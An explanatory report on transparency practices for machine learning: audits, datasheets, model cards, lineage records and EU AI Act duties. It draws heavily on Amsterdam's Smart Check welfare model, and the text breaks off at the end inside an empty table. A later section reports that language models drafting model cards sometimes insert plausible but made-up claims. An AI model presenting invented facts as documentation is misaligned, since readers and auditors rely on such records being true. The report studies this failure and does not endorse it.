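# Audits and code documentation as transparency practices for machine learning systems: what they reveal and what they miss

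## What audits and documentation are meant to show

A machine learning system is software that derives its behaviour from examples. To build one that spots doubtful benefit claims, programmers give a computer a few thousand past claims with their outcomes, and a training procedure finds patterns that link the claims to the outcomes. The result is a model, a set of numbers called learned parameters that turns the details of a new claim into a score. Because nobody wrote the scoring rule by hand, a person who reads those numbers learns little about where they came from. People depend on what the developers recorded while building the model to find that out.

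Documentation is the written record of how a team built and tested a system, what the system contains and what it is for. An artifact is any item that development or an audit produces, such as a dataset, a code file, a log or a test report. An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of its development, against stated claims, rules or standards. In *ABOUT ML*, a proposal for standardising documentation, Raji and Yang (2019) treat it as both a document and the process of writing it, because writing prompts a team to think about consequences at each stage. They distinguish internal documentation, which can be long and helps colleagues work together, from the version for outsiders.

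### Building a model that ranks benefit claims

Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented case. The city began designing the model in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers did by hand. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents through a public records request and published its analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A companion story, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), covers the people involved. The project went through much the same stages that *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes for machine learning in general, and at each stage somebody made a choice that changed which residents would be investigated.

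Developers first define a target, which is what the model will predict. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection, and it chose to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Predicting proven fraud would have picked out different people, because an application with an honest mistake can be worth investigating. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, describes turning a goal into a target as discretionary work that later assessments of fairness often take for granted.

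Audits and documentation are also meant to show the data and its labels, which are the recorded answers for past examples. The city used 3,400 earlier investigations, labelled by its own employees, and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The sample was also lopsided, with more than half of the training cases labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged around 7% in their ordinary work. Past interventions can also distort labels. A child-welfare hotline worker needs to know the risk to a child if nobody steps in, but the files on investigated families record what happened after somebody did. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines this mismatch with synthetic records.

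The team then writes code that, among other things, turns raw files into inputs, the characteristics the model receives. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postal codes, which can correlate with ethnicity. It removed age after feedback from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others.

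Developers decide how much each labelled example counts when they train the model. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, so the team reweighted the examples. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the opposite among the rest. In tests, the gap by nationality largely disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

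To test a model, developers run it on cases that it did not see in training and count the errors. They must also choose how to count. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's first model:

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
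| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who merited no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Better engineering would not have removed this conflict. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the proportion of applicants who merited no investigation, which was about 53% in the Dutch group and 40% in the non-Dutch group. While those proportions differ, making the shares equal means the rates must differ. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that applicants in every group would be equally likely to be investigated needlessly.

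Someone must then set a threshold, the score above which an application goes to an investigator. Amsterdam set it at 0.56. A lower threshold sends more people to investigators needlessly, and a higher one lets more faulty applications through. Judging by the pilot results, Lighthouse Reports thought 0.56 was probably too low.

Deployment means using the model on live cases. In an earlier trial, investigators had re-checked flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. In the city's 2023 pilot, they could respond to a flag by asking for bank statements or visiting a home. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty claims. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the reverse of the first version's bias. The city stopped the pilot that November.

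### What, how, who and why

A reader of such a system's records may want to know what the developers built, how they built it, who made the decisions, and why. Few artifacts cover all four. A list of Smart Check's inputs and its threshold covers what the city built. The training cases, the code and the reweighting procedure show how the city built it. Approvals and objections show who made the decisions. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, while the Participation Council wrote in March 2022 that the city should discontinue it. The rationale for a choice covers why, and consists of the reasons for it, the alternatives, and the grounds for rejecting them.

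Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that published summaries of a model describe it at a single moment. Engineering logs record code versions, datasets and settings over time, but they often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. After a complaint, an organisation may have to reconstruct those details from configuration files and email threads.

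Traceability is the ability to follow a deployed system back to the data, code, settings and people that produced it. Some software vocabularies define it more broadly, and one defines it partly as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes that definition but distinguishes traceability from "justifiability", which is whether the evidence available at the time supported moving a system into use. The distinction is useful because a team can trace a model perfectly and still have had no good grounds for releasing it.

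Explaining one of a model's outputs does not explain how people developed the model. Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that is easier to interpret than most, so a caseworker could see which characteristics had raised an applicant's score. The applicant could not learn from this why the city had picked those characteristics, who had labelled the old investigations, or why the threshold was 0.56. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes Selbst and Barocas's call for explanations of the development process as well as the model, and proposes a five-stage internal audit.

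The same disparity in a model's outputs can have different causes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women to the data, and the disparity shrinks. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that underrates women, but it doesn't help because his labels are human ratings that already undervalue women. Both could see the disparity in the outputs, but they needed to know how each dataset was created to know what to fix.

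Technical training does not supply that knowledge. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gave 37 graduate students, all with at least one earlier machine learning course, a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. The students then had half an hour in small teams to trace the source of a harm in a field they had chosen, and many struggled. One team working on child welfare attributed disparities against Black communities to the tool's use of only three racial categories, though no plausible mechanism connects the two. Others gave "biased data" as the cause and proposed collecting more. The students had no access to a real project's files, so the exercise shows how hard it is to guess the source of a harm, but not how much good records would have helped.

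### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system check it, ideally employees from outside the team that built it. In an external audit, outsiders check it, whether the organisation hires them, a law requires the audit, or they act on their own initiative, as Lighthouse Reports did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" only for hired auditors and calls regulators, journalists and other unhired outsiders "third-party". The distinction matters because a company that announces an external audit may have written the contract that sets the audit's scope.

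Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, and can raise objections before launch. Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors tend to arrive after deployment, when the system may already have hurt people. But internal auditors are less independent. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) says the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that performs it, and suggests that a product team checking its own work should call the exercise "evaluation" or "assurance".

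Auditors also differ in what they may inspect. Black-box access lets an auditor only send a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the internals, such as code and learned parameters. These categories are not settled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts source code in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data and the developer's own test findings. Some people define an audit partly by the access it involves. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book *Auditing AI*, describes audits as probing a system without direct access to its internals, in an interview with Scheffler (2026), *Opening AI's black box*. On that description, reading a developer's files would not count as an audit.

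Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They favour it because it protects trade secrets, works on any type of model and yields evidence that is clearly attributable to the system under test. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault. The two papers partly agree, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. An auditor with black-box access could have measured how often Smart Check flagged each group, but could not have seen the reweighting or the argument for it.

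### Where the practices came from

Other industries developed most of these practices first. In aerospace and other safety-critical engineering, traceability means linking a product's requirements to their sources and to the design that meets them. Raji and colleagues, who draw on these industries' practices, warn that AI developers often struggle to trace where a large dataset came from, let alone relate a model's parameters to a requirement.

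Medical-device makers in the United States kept a design history file, a collection of records showing that they had developed a device according to an approved plan. The rule behind it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), required a dated signature on design requirements and the presence at each design review of somebody with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The same regulations barred people from auditing matters for which they were directly responsible. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the revision that added design controls took effect in June 1997, and an amended regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485 replaced it on February 2, 2026. The term "design history file" does not appear in the new regulation, as Quality Digest notes, though manufacturers must still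 meet design and development requirements through the ISO standard. The law firm Jones Day notes in *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) that the old language excluding internal quality audit reports is also gone.

Finance contributed internal controls, the procedures a company builds into its work to prevent and catch errors and fraud. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand and worked "around the computer", much as a black-box auditor does now. According to Raji and colleagues, the Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to put controls inside their accounting systems, which auditors then had to examine directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required closer attention to financial reporting and fraud.

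Audit practices borrowed from aerospace and device engineering have limits when applied to machine learning. Engineers in those fields work largely from written requirements, with formal checks along the way. Machine learning teams revise quickly and repeatedly, and may never write their requirements down. Without written requirements, an auditor can't trace a result back to what the team intended.

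### Three tests for any record or audit

A reader can judge any of these practices by whether the record is true and complete, whether it contains reasons, and whether anyone acts on it. Smart Check's results are mixed on each of the three.

Amsterdam's public description of the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, is marked "out of use" and was last changed in September 2025. It still describes the pilot as under way and lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, though the pilot confirmed neither. The register dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. Azarang notes that auditing standards rank asking people as weak evidence, to be combined with inspecting the records or redoing the work. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis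 for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the results were substantively the same.

An accurate record may still lack reasons. The register entry lists the kinds of data the model used but doesn't explain why the city chose them, and it omits both the threshold and the fairness measure. Elsewhere the city did argue for its measure, rejecting the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of predictions. Someone who believes a flag should mean the same thing for every group can contest that argument, but a number such as 0.56, given without reasons, is much harder to contest.

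Diakopoulos writes that audits produce information that other people have to understand and use. They may also get it too late. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lender Upstart that began with a 2020 agreement. Investigators found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants, then searched for a less discriminatory model by trying one combination of inputs after another. They found one, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

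In Amsterdam, the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, acted on the pilot's results, and applications went back to caseworkers. He later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city's tests had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

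## Documenting the data and the model

Teams usually use two documents to describe a model and its data. A datasheet is a structured set of answers about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card is a short document on the trained model, covering its intended uses, training, test results and limitations. Researchers proposed the two formats in 2018 and 2019. A team can write either document in a day, and can complete every section without telling the reader anything useful.

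### Writing a datasheet

Electronics manufacturers ship each component with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar sheet for each dataset. It contains questions in seven sections, which follow the dataset from the first idea to its maintenance.

Gebru and colleagues recommend that a team read every question in the datasheet before collecting any data, because a question about consent can still change the plan. The team then answers the questions about contents and collection once it has collected the data, those about labelling once it has finished labelling, and those about distribution before sharing the data with anyone else, including colleagues in the same organisation.

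The table below gives one answer per section for Amsterdam's Smart Check. The useful answers draw on published facts about the project, except those on distribution and maintenance, which are hypothetical.

| Section and what it covers | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: the purpose, who made the dataset, who paid | "For model training." | "To train a model that picks welfare applications for investigation, a choice caseworkers now make by hand. The label means 'worth investigating', which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud." |
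| Composition: what each record represents, how many there are, whether they are a fair sample, known errors, sensitive details | "3,400 cases." | "3,400 past investigations. More than half carry the label 'investigation-worthy', while caseworkers flag around 7% of applications in ordinary work. The sample does not resemble the daily intake." |
| Collection: source, period, sampling, who did the work, ethical review, notice and consent | "From city systems." | "From files on applicants whom the city had investigated. The data cannot show what caseworkers missed among everyone else." |
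| Preprocessing and labelling: cleaning, deletions, the labelling method, whether the raw data survives | "Yes, the cases are labelled." | "City employees labelled the cases, and the definition left room for personal judgement. If they suspected one group too readily, the labels repeat that." |
| Uses: past and possible uses, foreseeable harms, tasks to avoid | "No restrictions." | "Do not use it to estimate how common fraud is. It holds only investigated applications, and the label does not mean fraud." |
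| Distribution: who may have the data, when and on what terms | "Internal." | "City staff only, because the files describe identifiable people. Outside reviewers can send code for the city to run." |
| Maintenance: owner, corrections, updates, retention limits, old versions | "Yes." | "The analytics team keeps every version, with a list of the cases used for training and for testing. Report errors to the named owner." |

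Each useful answer would let someone who has never met the team make a decision, such as whether to trust an error rate or whom to ask about a mistake. Amsterdam later needed the kind of detail given in the maintenance answer, because the city could not recreate its original split between training and test cases.

Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising their datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies. They reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no replies. They also moved the legal and ethical questions out of a separate section, which teams tended to skip, and into the stages where they arise. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, so that an engineer describes what notice people received and leaves the legal judgement to somebody else. They did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset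 contains, so an auditor still has to compare the answers with the data.

### How practitioners answer the questions

Working professionals have given answers similar to the empty ones in the table. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. Between two interviews, they asked each participant to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset from recent work. One participant, asked to describe the labels, wrote "Yes the comments are labeled." Another said only that the dataset's purpose was to train a particular model. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the data should not be used for. Only one of the 11 completed datasheets the researchers analysed was consistently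 detailed.

Part of the trouble was the time the form took. It had 51 questions over 15 pages, and most people spent between half an hour and three hours on it. The participant who wrote the detailed datasheet spent five or six hours, but only one or two of those answering the questions and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," another participant said.

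Participants also lacked knowledge that their colleagues had. Those who prepared data for models often didn't know how somebody else had collected it, and those who ran the collection struggled with questions about labelling. When stuck, they tended to leave a blank or write that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. A reader can't tell from such a blank whether the fact is unknowable or nobody asked. Adding the name of the person who would know takes little effort.

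Heger and colleagues were most concerned that participants did not connect the questions with possible harm. Participants wrote about whether company policy permitted a use, and much less about whether the data suited it. In a project like Amsterdam's, a data protection officer could likewise approve the use of old investigation files without anyone having asked whether those files are a sound guide to new applicants.

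The exercise probably made datasheets look harder to fill in than they need to be. The researchers handed over all the questions at once, without the advice on when to answer each. Ten of the 14 participants also chose data that arrives continuously, so a question such as "how many records are there?" had no stable answer. The study is better evidence of what a manager will get by emailing a long form to busy people after the work is finished than of how well datasheets work. The researchers say they were not evaluating datasheets.

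One of the four teams was already keeping simple datasheets before the study. It started after somebody developed a model on a dataset whose origins nobody had recorded. A team member described that data as very useful, but "useless just because there was no documentation on it."

### Datasheets written after the fact

An outsider who writes a datasheet years later can still count the records, but often cannot find out what the original team did or why. Gebru and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and elsewhere released in 2007. They worked from published papers and the project's website, and picked this dataset largely because its creators had documented it well.

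Even so, the answer to three of the questions was "Unknown": whether anyone had carried out an ethical review, whether the people in the photographs had been notified, and whether anyone had analysed the possible effects on them. Only the original team could have answered these questions, from memory or private files.

The datasheet also contains slips that an insider might have caught. The answer on whether the people pictured were notified is "Unknown", yet two questions later the datasheet states that nobody had explicitly informed them. The main text lists 5,749 people, but a summary table lists 5,649. The first figure is right, since 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one make 5,749. The answer to a question about sensitive details, such as racial origin, is that nothing in the dataset is confidential because it all came from news stories, which does not address whether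 the dataset contains such details.

In a later study, crowd workers judged the age, gender and race of the people pictured, and the datasheet reports that 77.5% were male and 83.5% white. Anyone who still has the files can make measurements like these. Someone writing a datasheet for Smart Check today could likewise count the labels in the 3,400 cases, but would have to ask caseworkers what they had meant by "investigation-worthy" several years earlier. Their answers would also come too late to change how the city collected or labelled the data.

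### Whether a datasheet helps its readers

One small experiment has tested whether people who receive a datasheet notice more problems. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), a dissertation, describes the experiment, which also appeared as a paper in 2021. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior" on its security cameras. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, received a datasheet as well. All 23 worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and Boyd then interviewed them, gradually approaching the subject of ethics.

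| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In the interview, when asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference in the top row, 64% against 33%, is large but comes from very few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.22, meaning that if datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

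The engineers' behaviour during the task makes a benefit more plausible. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, and four of them raised their first issue while reading it. Even an answer admitting that something wasn't done can evidently be useful. One engineer began by joking that most of the contents didn't matter for the job, but said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching the question about effects on the people pictured, where the answer was that nobody had analysed them.

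Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment and stated outright in it that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. Readers of the datasheets that Heger and colleagues collected would have had less information. The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and this timing may also have raised the numbers in both groups.

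Engineers who noticed a problem also did not always propose a fix. Boyd observed few decisions during the task, and the remedies that engineers suggested in the interviews varied a great deal. Many worried about privacy and consent, but only two proposed doing anything about them. Most had ideas for correcting the racial imbalance, and one planned to darken existing photographs of light-skinned people, which would change skin tone but not facial features. All four engineers who considered finding a different dataset had received the datasheet. The engineers did not have to build the system or defend their choices to an employer.

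Asking people directly may work as well as giving them a document. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview. Boyd suggests that organisations ask engineers such questions at irregular intervals, because engineers could soon start answering "no" automatically if a question appeared on every form.

### Writing a model card

A model card documents a trained model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. Most templates follow a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The proposed card begins with details such as the model's type, version and owner, followed by its intended uses and the uses its developers advise against. It then lists "factors", the groups or conditions across which performance might differ, such as applicants' nationality or family situation. The card also reports the measures used,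 the decision threshold, the training and test data, and the results for each factor alone and in combination. It ends with ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations.

The following extract again uses published facts about Smart Check, but the restriction under intended use and the reference to a decision record (a short dated note of a choice and its reasons) are hypothetical.

| Section | Empty answer | Useful answer |
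|---|---|---|
| Model details | "Explainable boosting machine, version 2." | "Explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, trained on reweighted cases. Gender and nationality are not inputs. The team removed age after the Participation Council commented on it." |
| Intended use | "Supports caseworkers." | "Selects new applications for an investigator to examine. Do not use a score as grounds for rejecting anyone." |
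| Decision threshold | "0.56" | "Applications scoring above 0.56 go to an investigator. A lower threshold sends more people there needlessly, and a higher one lets more faulty applications through. For the reasons, see the decision record." |
| Results by group | "Bias tested and mitigated." | "Version 1 wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. In tests, reweighting largely closed the gap by nationality but widened the one between full-time parents and others." |
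| Caveats | "May not generalise." | "In the 2023 pilot, the model flagged more people than the old process and found faulty claims no better. It wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city stopped using it." |

"Bias tested and mitigated" is the most harmful of the empty answers because it sounds like a result. A reader can't tell which groups the team compared, how it counted errors, or whether the fix harmed somebody else. The last row also shows why a model card needs revising after launch, since a card the city finished before the pilot would contain none of that row's information.

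A model card can leave out much of what happens around the model. For example, two offices could use the same scores, but one might ask flagged applicants for a bank statement while the other sends someone to their homes. Developers of large AI products often publish a system card, a longer report that deals mainly with the testing and risks of a model or product. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared such documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 went into most detail on the behaviour of the whole system, such as the risks when a model acts on its own. Meta's documents for Llama 4 gave more space to environmental footprint and the later stages of training. All three companies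 were free to choose what to cover, so a missing topic may mean that the developer didn't test for it or that it preferred not to publish the result.

### How much published cards leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of what developers put in model cards, though it is now a historical baseline. It covers every model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 1, 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most cards described how the developer had trained the model (74.3%), but far fewer had a section on limitations (17.4%) or evaluation (15.4%).

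Popular models had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models with a card, 39% of the cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. But the share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time, while more cards described training. Liang and colleagues found sections by searching for keywords, so they could count a single vague sentence as a section and miss a frank warning that used unusual words.

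Two recent studies report much higher figures, mostly because they examined different cards. Mamirov and colleagues rated 100 cards from Hugging Face. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description. The length requirement eliminated about three-quarters of the English cards, and removing near-duplicates and derived models left 48. They used a language model to sort each card's text into a standard template and corrected the results by hand.

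| | Liang and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues | Toma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards examined | 32,111 | 100 | 48, long and popular |
| Date of cards or study | October 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Training | 74.3% | not comparable | 94% name the training data |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | over 90% give measures | 85% give performance measures |
| Limitations or caveats | 17.4% | often present, rarely in depth | 94% |
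| Uses to avoid | in 8.1% of the sections on uses | about 60% | 60% |
| Decision threshold | not counted | not counted | 6% (3 cards) |
| Results for combined groups | not counted | not counted | 8% (4 cards) |

These figures can't show whether documentation has improved since 2022, because a 1,000-word card for a famous model would have differed from a random card in any year. The bottom rows show that even in a sample chosen for thoroughness, almost no card gave a decision threshold or results for combined groups, such as women of a particular nationality. Many shared models produce text or images and have no threshold to report. But for a model used to decide whom to investigate, the threshold determines how many people are affected, and a team that copies the format of a well-known card may leave the threshold out.

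Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models on the completeness of their public documentation, drawing partly on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Software searched the web for each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Several leading developers scored around 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The whole exercise cost less than $3, so it is practical to repeat often.

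A card can get a high score of this type even if its text is wrong, because the score measures only whether text on a topic exists. The weights also suit some systems better than others. Hazards from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons count for 5 points in 100 and tests of fairness and bias for 3, although fairness and bias should count for more in a welfare model. The paper is also inconsistent, referring to 23 subsections but listing 36 in its scoring table. Mamirov and colleagues did find that inconsistent section names make cards harder to compare. The 100 cards used 947 different names, including 97 for information about usage, so a reader searching for "intended use" could easily conclude, wrongly, that a card lacks it.

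### What happened when researchers added cards

Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether a good card changes how people use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging about 600 words and spent about 40 minutes on each. The researchers uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

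Their method, a difference-in-differences analysis, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If downloads rose by 5% across the website that month, they would rise in both groups, and the subtraction would remove the shared increase. The method assumes that downloads in the two groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had added cards.

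The results differed between the two batches. In the larger one, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and by 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the smaller batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The difference between those two groups had a p-value of 0.01. A confidence interval is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, so the rise in the smaller batch could have been modest or very large. The paper gives no combined estimate for all 42 models.

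Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The batch whose downloads rose had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the rise. The evidence supports little more than the abstract's claim that adding cards is "moderately correlated" with more downloads.

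Even a firm result would not show that cards make models safer to use. A download shows only that a person or script fetched a file, not whether anyone read the limitations, tested the model on their own population or decided against a risky use. A candid card could well reduce downloads by warning off people the model doesn't suit, which would count as a failure by this measure. A better study would give people a task for which a model is a poor choice and compare how many choose it with and without the card.

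### Cards drafted by language models

Because writing cards is slow and unpopular, researchers have turned to language models to draft them. Toma and colleagues built a tool that reads the files stored with a model, such as its research paper and configuration files, and fills in a standard card. They tested it on the same 48 models, and 26 of the drafts (54%) contained no factual errors. The typical draft among the rest had one faulty section out of 34.

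The judges were also language models. Two compared each section with the files the draft cited, and a third settled disagreements. A "correct" section was therefore one that the judges found consistent with its cited files, which could be wrong or out of date. Toma and colleagues did not check by hand whether the flagged errors were real.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Some of these arose because the sources disagreed. The draft for one version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper said its audio input had 80 frequency channels, as in the research paper, but that version's configuration file specifies 128. Roughly another 23% of the errors were plausible but made-up claims. For example, one draft stated that a model specialised in a certain language, based only on the model's name. The rest cited files that the judges could not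 find or verify.

Language models draft documentation best when the facts are already written down. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models draft cards from research papers and compared the drafts with reference cards built from more sources. On average, the drafts covered more than 70% of the expected fields on topics such as model details and performance, but fewer than half on ethical considerations and maintenance. Dataset cards were harder to draft than model cards because papers tend to cover datasets as a side issue, with little about privacy or upkeep.

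Thin sources were only one cause. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best model the fuller set of sources, its drafts barely improved, and they concluded that it was missing details scattered through long documents. Newer models may overcome that weakness, but they cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. A language model given Smart Check's files could list the 15 inputs, find the threshold in the code and copy out the test results. Without a written record, it could not determine whether caseworkers had treated some applicants with more suspicion than others, or why the city settled on 0.56, though it might still produce a fluent paragraph on either point.

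Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the questions are mainly meant to make a team reflect while it can still change course. The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted as much automation as possible, partly to keep documents up to date. Both have a point, but largely about different parts of the document. Software can count records and copy version numbers more reliably than an engineer can. In Liang and colleagues' sample, tools had automatically written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, which few developers covered otherwise. Someone who took part in the work needs to write the sections on purpose, the meaning of the labels, foreseeable harms and uses to avoid. If a language model drafts those sections anyway, the card should name the person who checked each statement and the source that person used.

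### What the EU AI Act requires

Documentation of this kind is a legal duty for some systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, so a tool like Smart Check would very likely qualify. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but does not have to publish it.

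Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, and Mamirov and colleagues used it as one of the baselines for their scoring. The list covers most of what belongs in a datasheet and a model card, and it even uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. Providers must describe:

- the system's purpose, version and general logic
- the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
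- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the tests and measures used, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's accuracy, including for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used
- the risk management system, later changes, and the plan for monitoring the system in use

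The demand for reasons goes further than most model cards do. An entry that gave Smart Check's threshold as 0.56 without giving a reason for it would probably not meet that demand.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document training and testing for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Some of the duties do not apply to certain open-source models.

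As adopted, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as deciding benefit eligibility, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only once the European Parliament and the Council have adopted the postponement and it has entered into force. Providers should check Article 113 of the current consolidated text before relying on them.

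## Tracing a model back to its code, data and training run

Datasheets and model cards describe a system in words. Someone investigating a particular wrong decision also needs the exact versions of the files that produced the model. Lineage is the recorded chain of versions that links a trained model to its data, code and earlier models. Teams have to record lineage as they work, mostly with software that saves the details automatically, because people rarely remember them a year later.

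### What to save

Developers keep their code in version control software, which stores every saved state of the code. The software records each saved change as a commit, with its author, date and a short message.

Data files are often too large for the tools that track code, so teams identify them with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Two people whose files have the same hash can be practically certain that the files are identical. Nobody can turn a hash back into the file, so the team must also store a snapshot, a copy of the data that nobody edits.

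The table lists what a team should save for each training run. The examples belong to an invented city whose model resembles Smart Check.

| What to save | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
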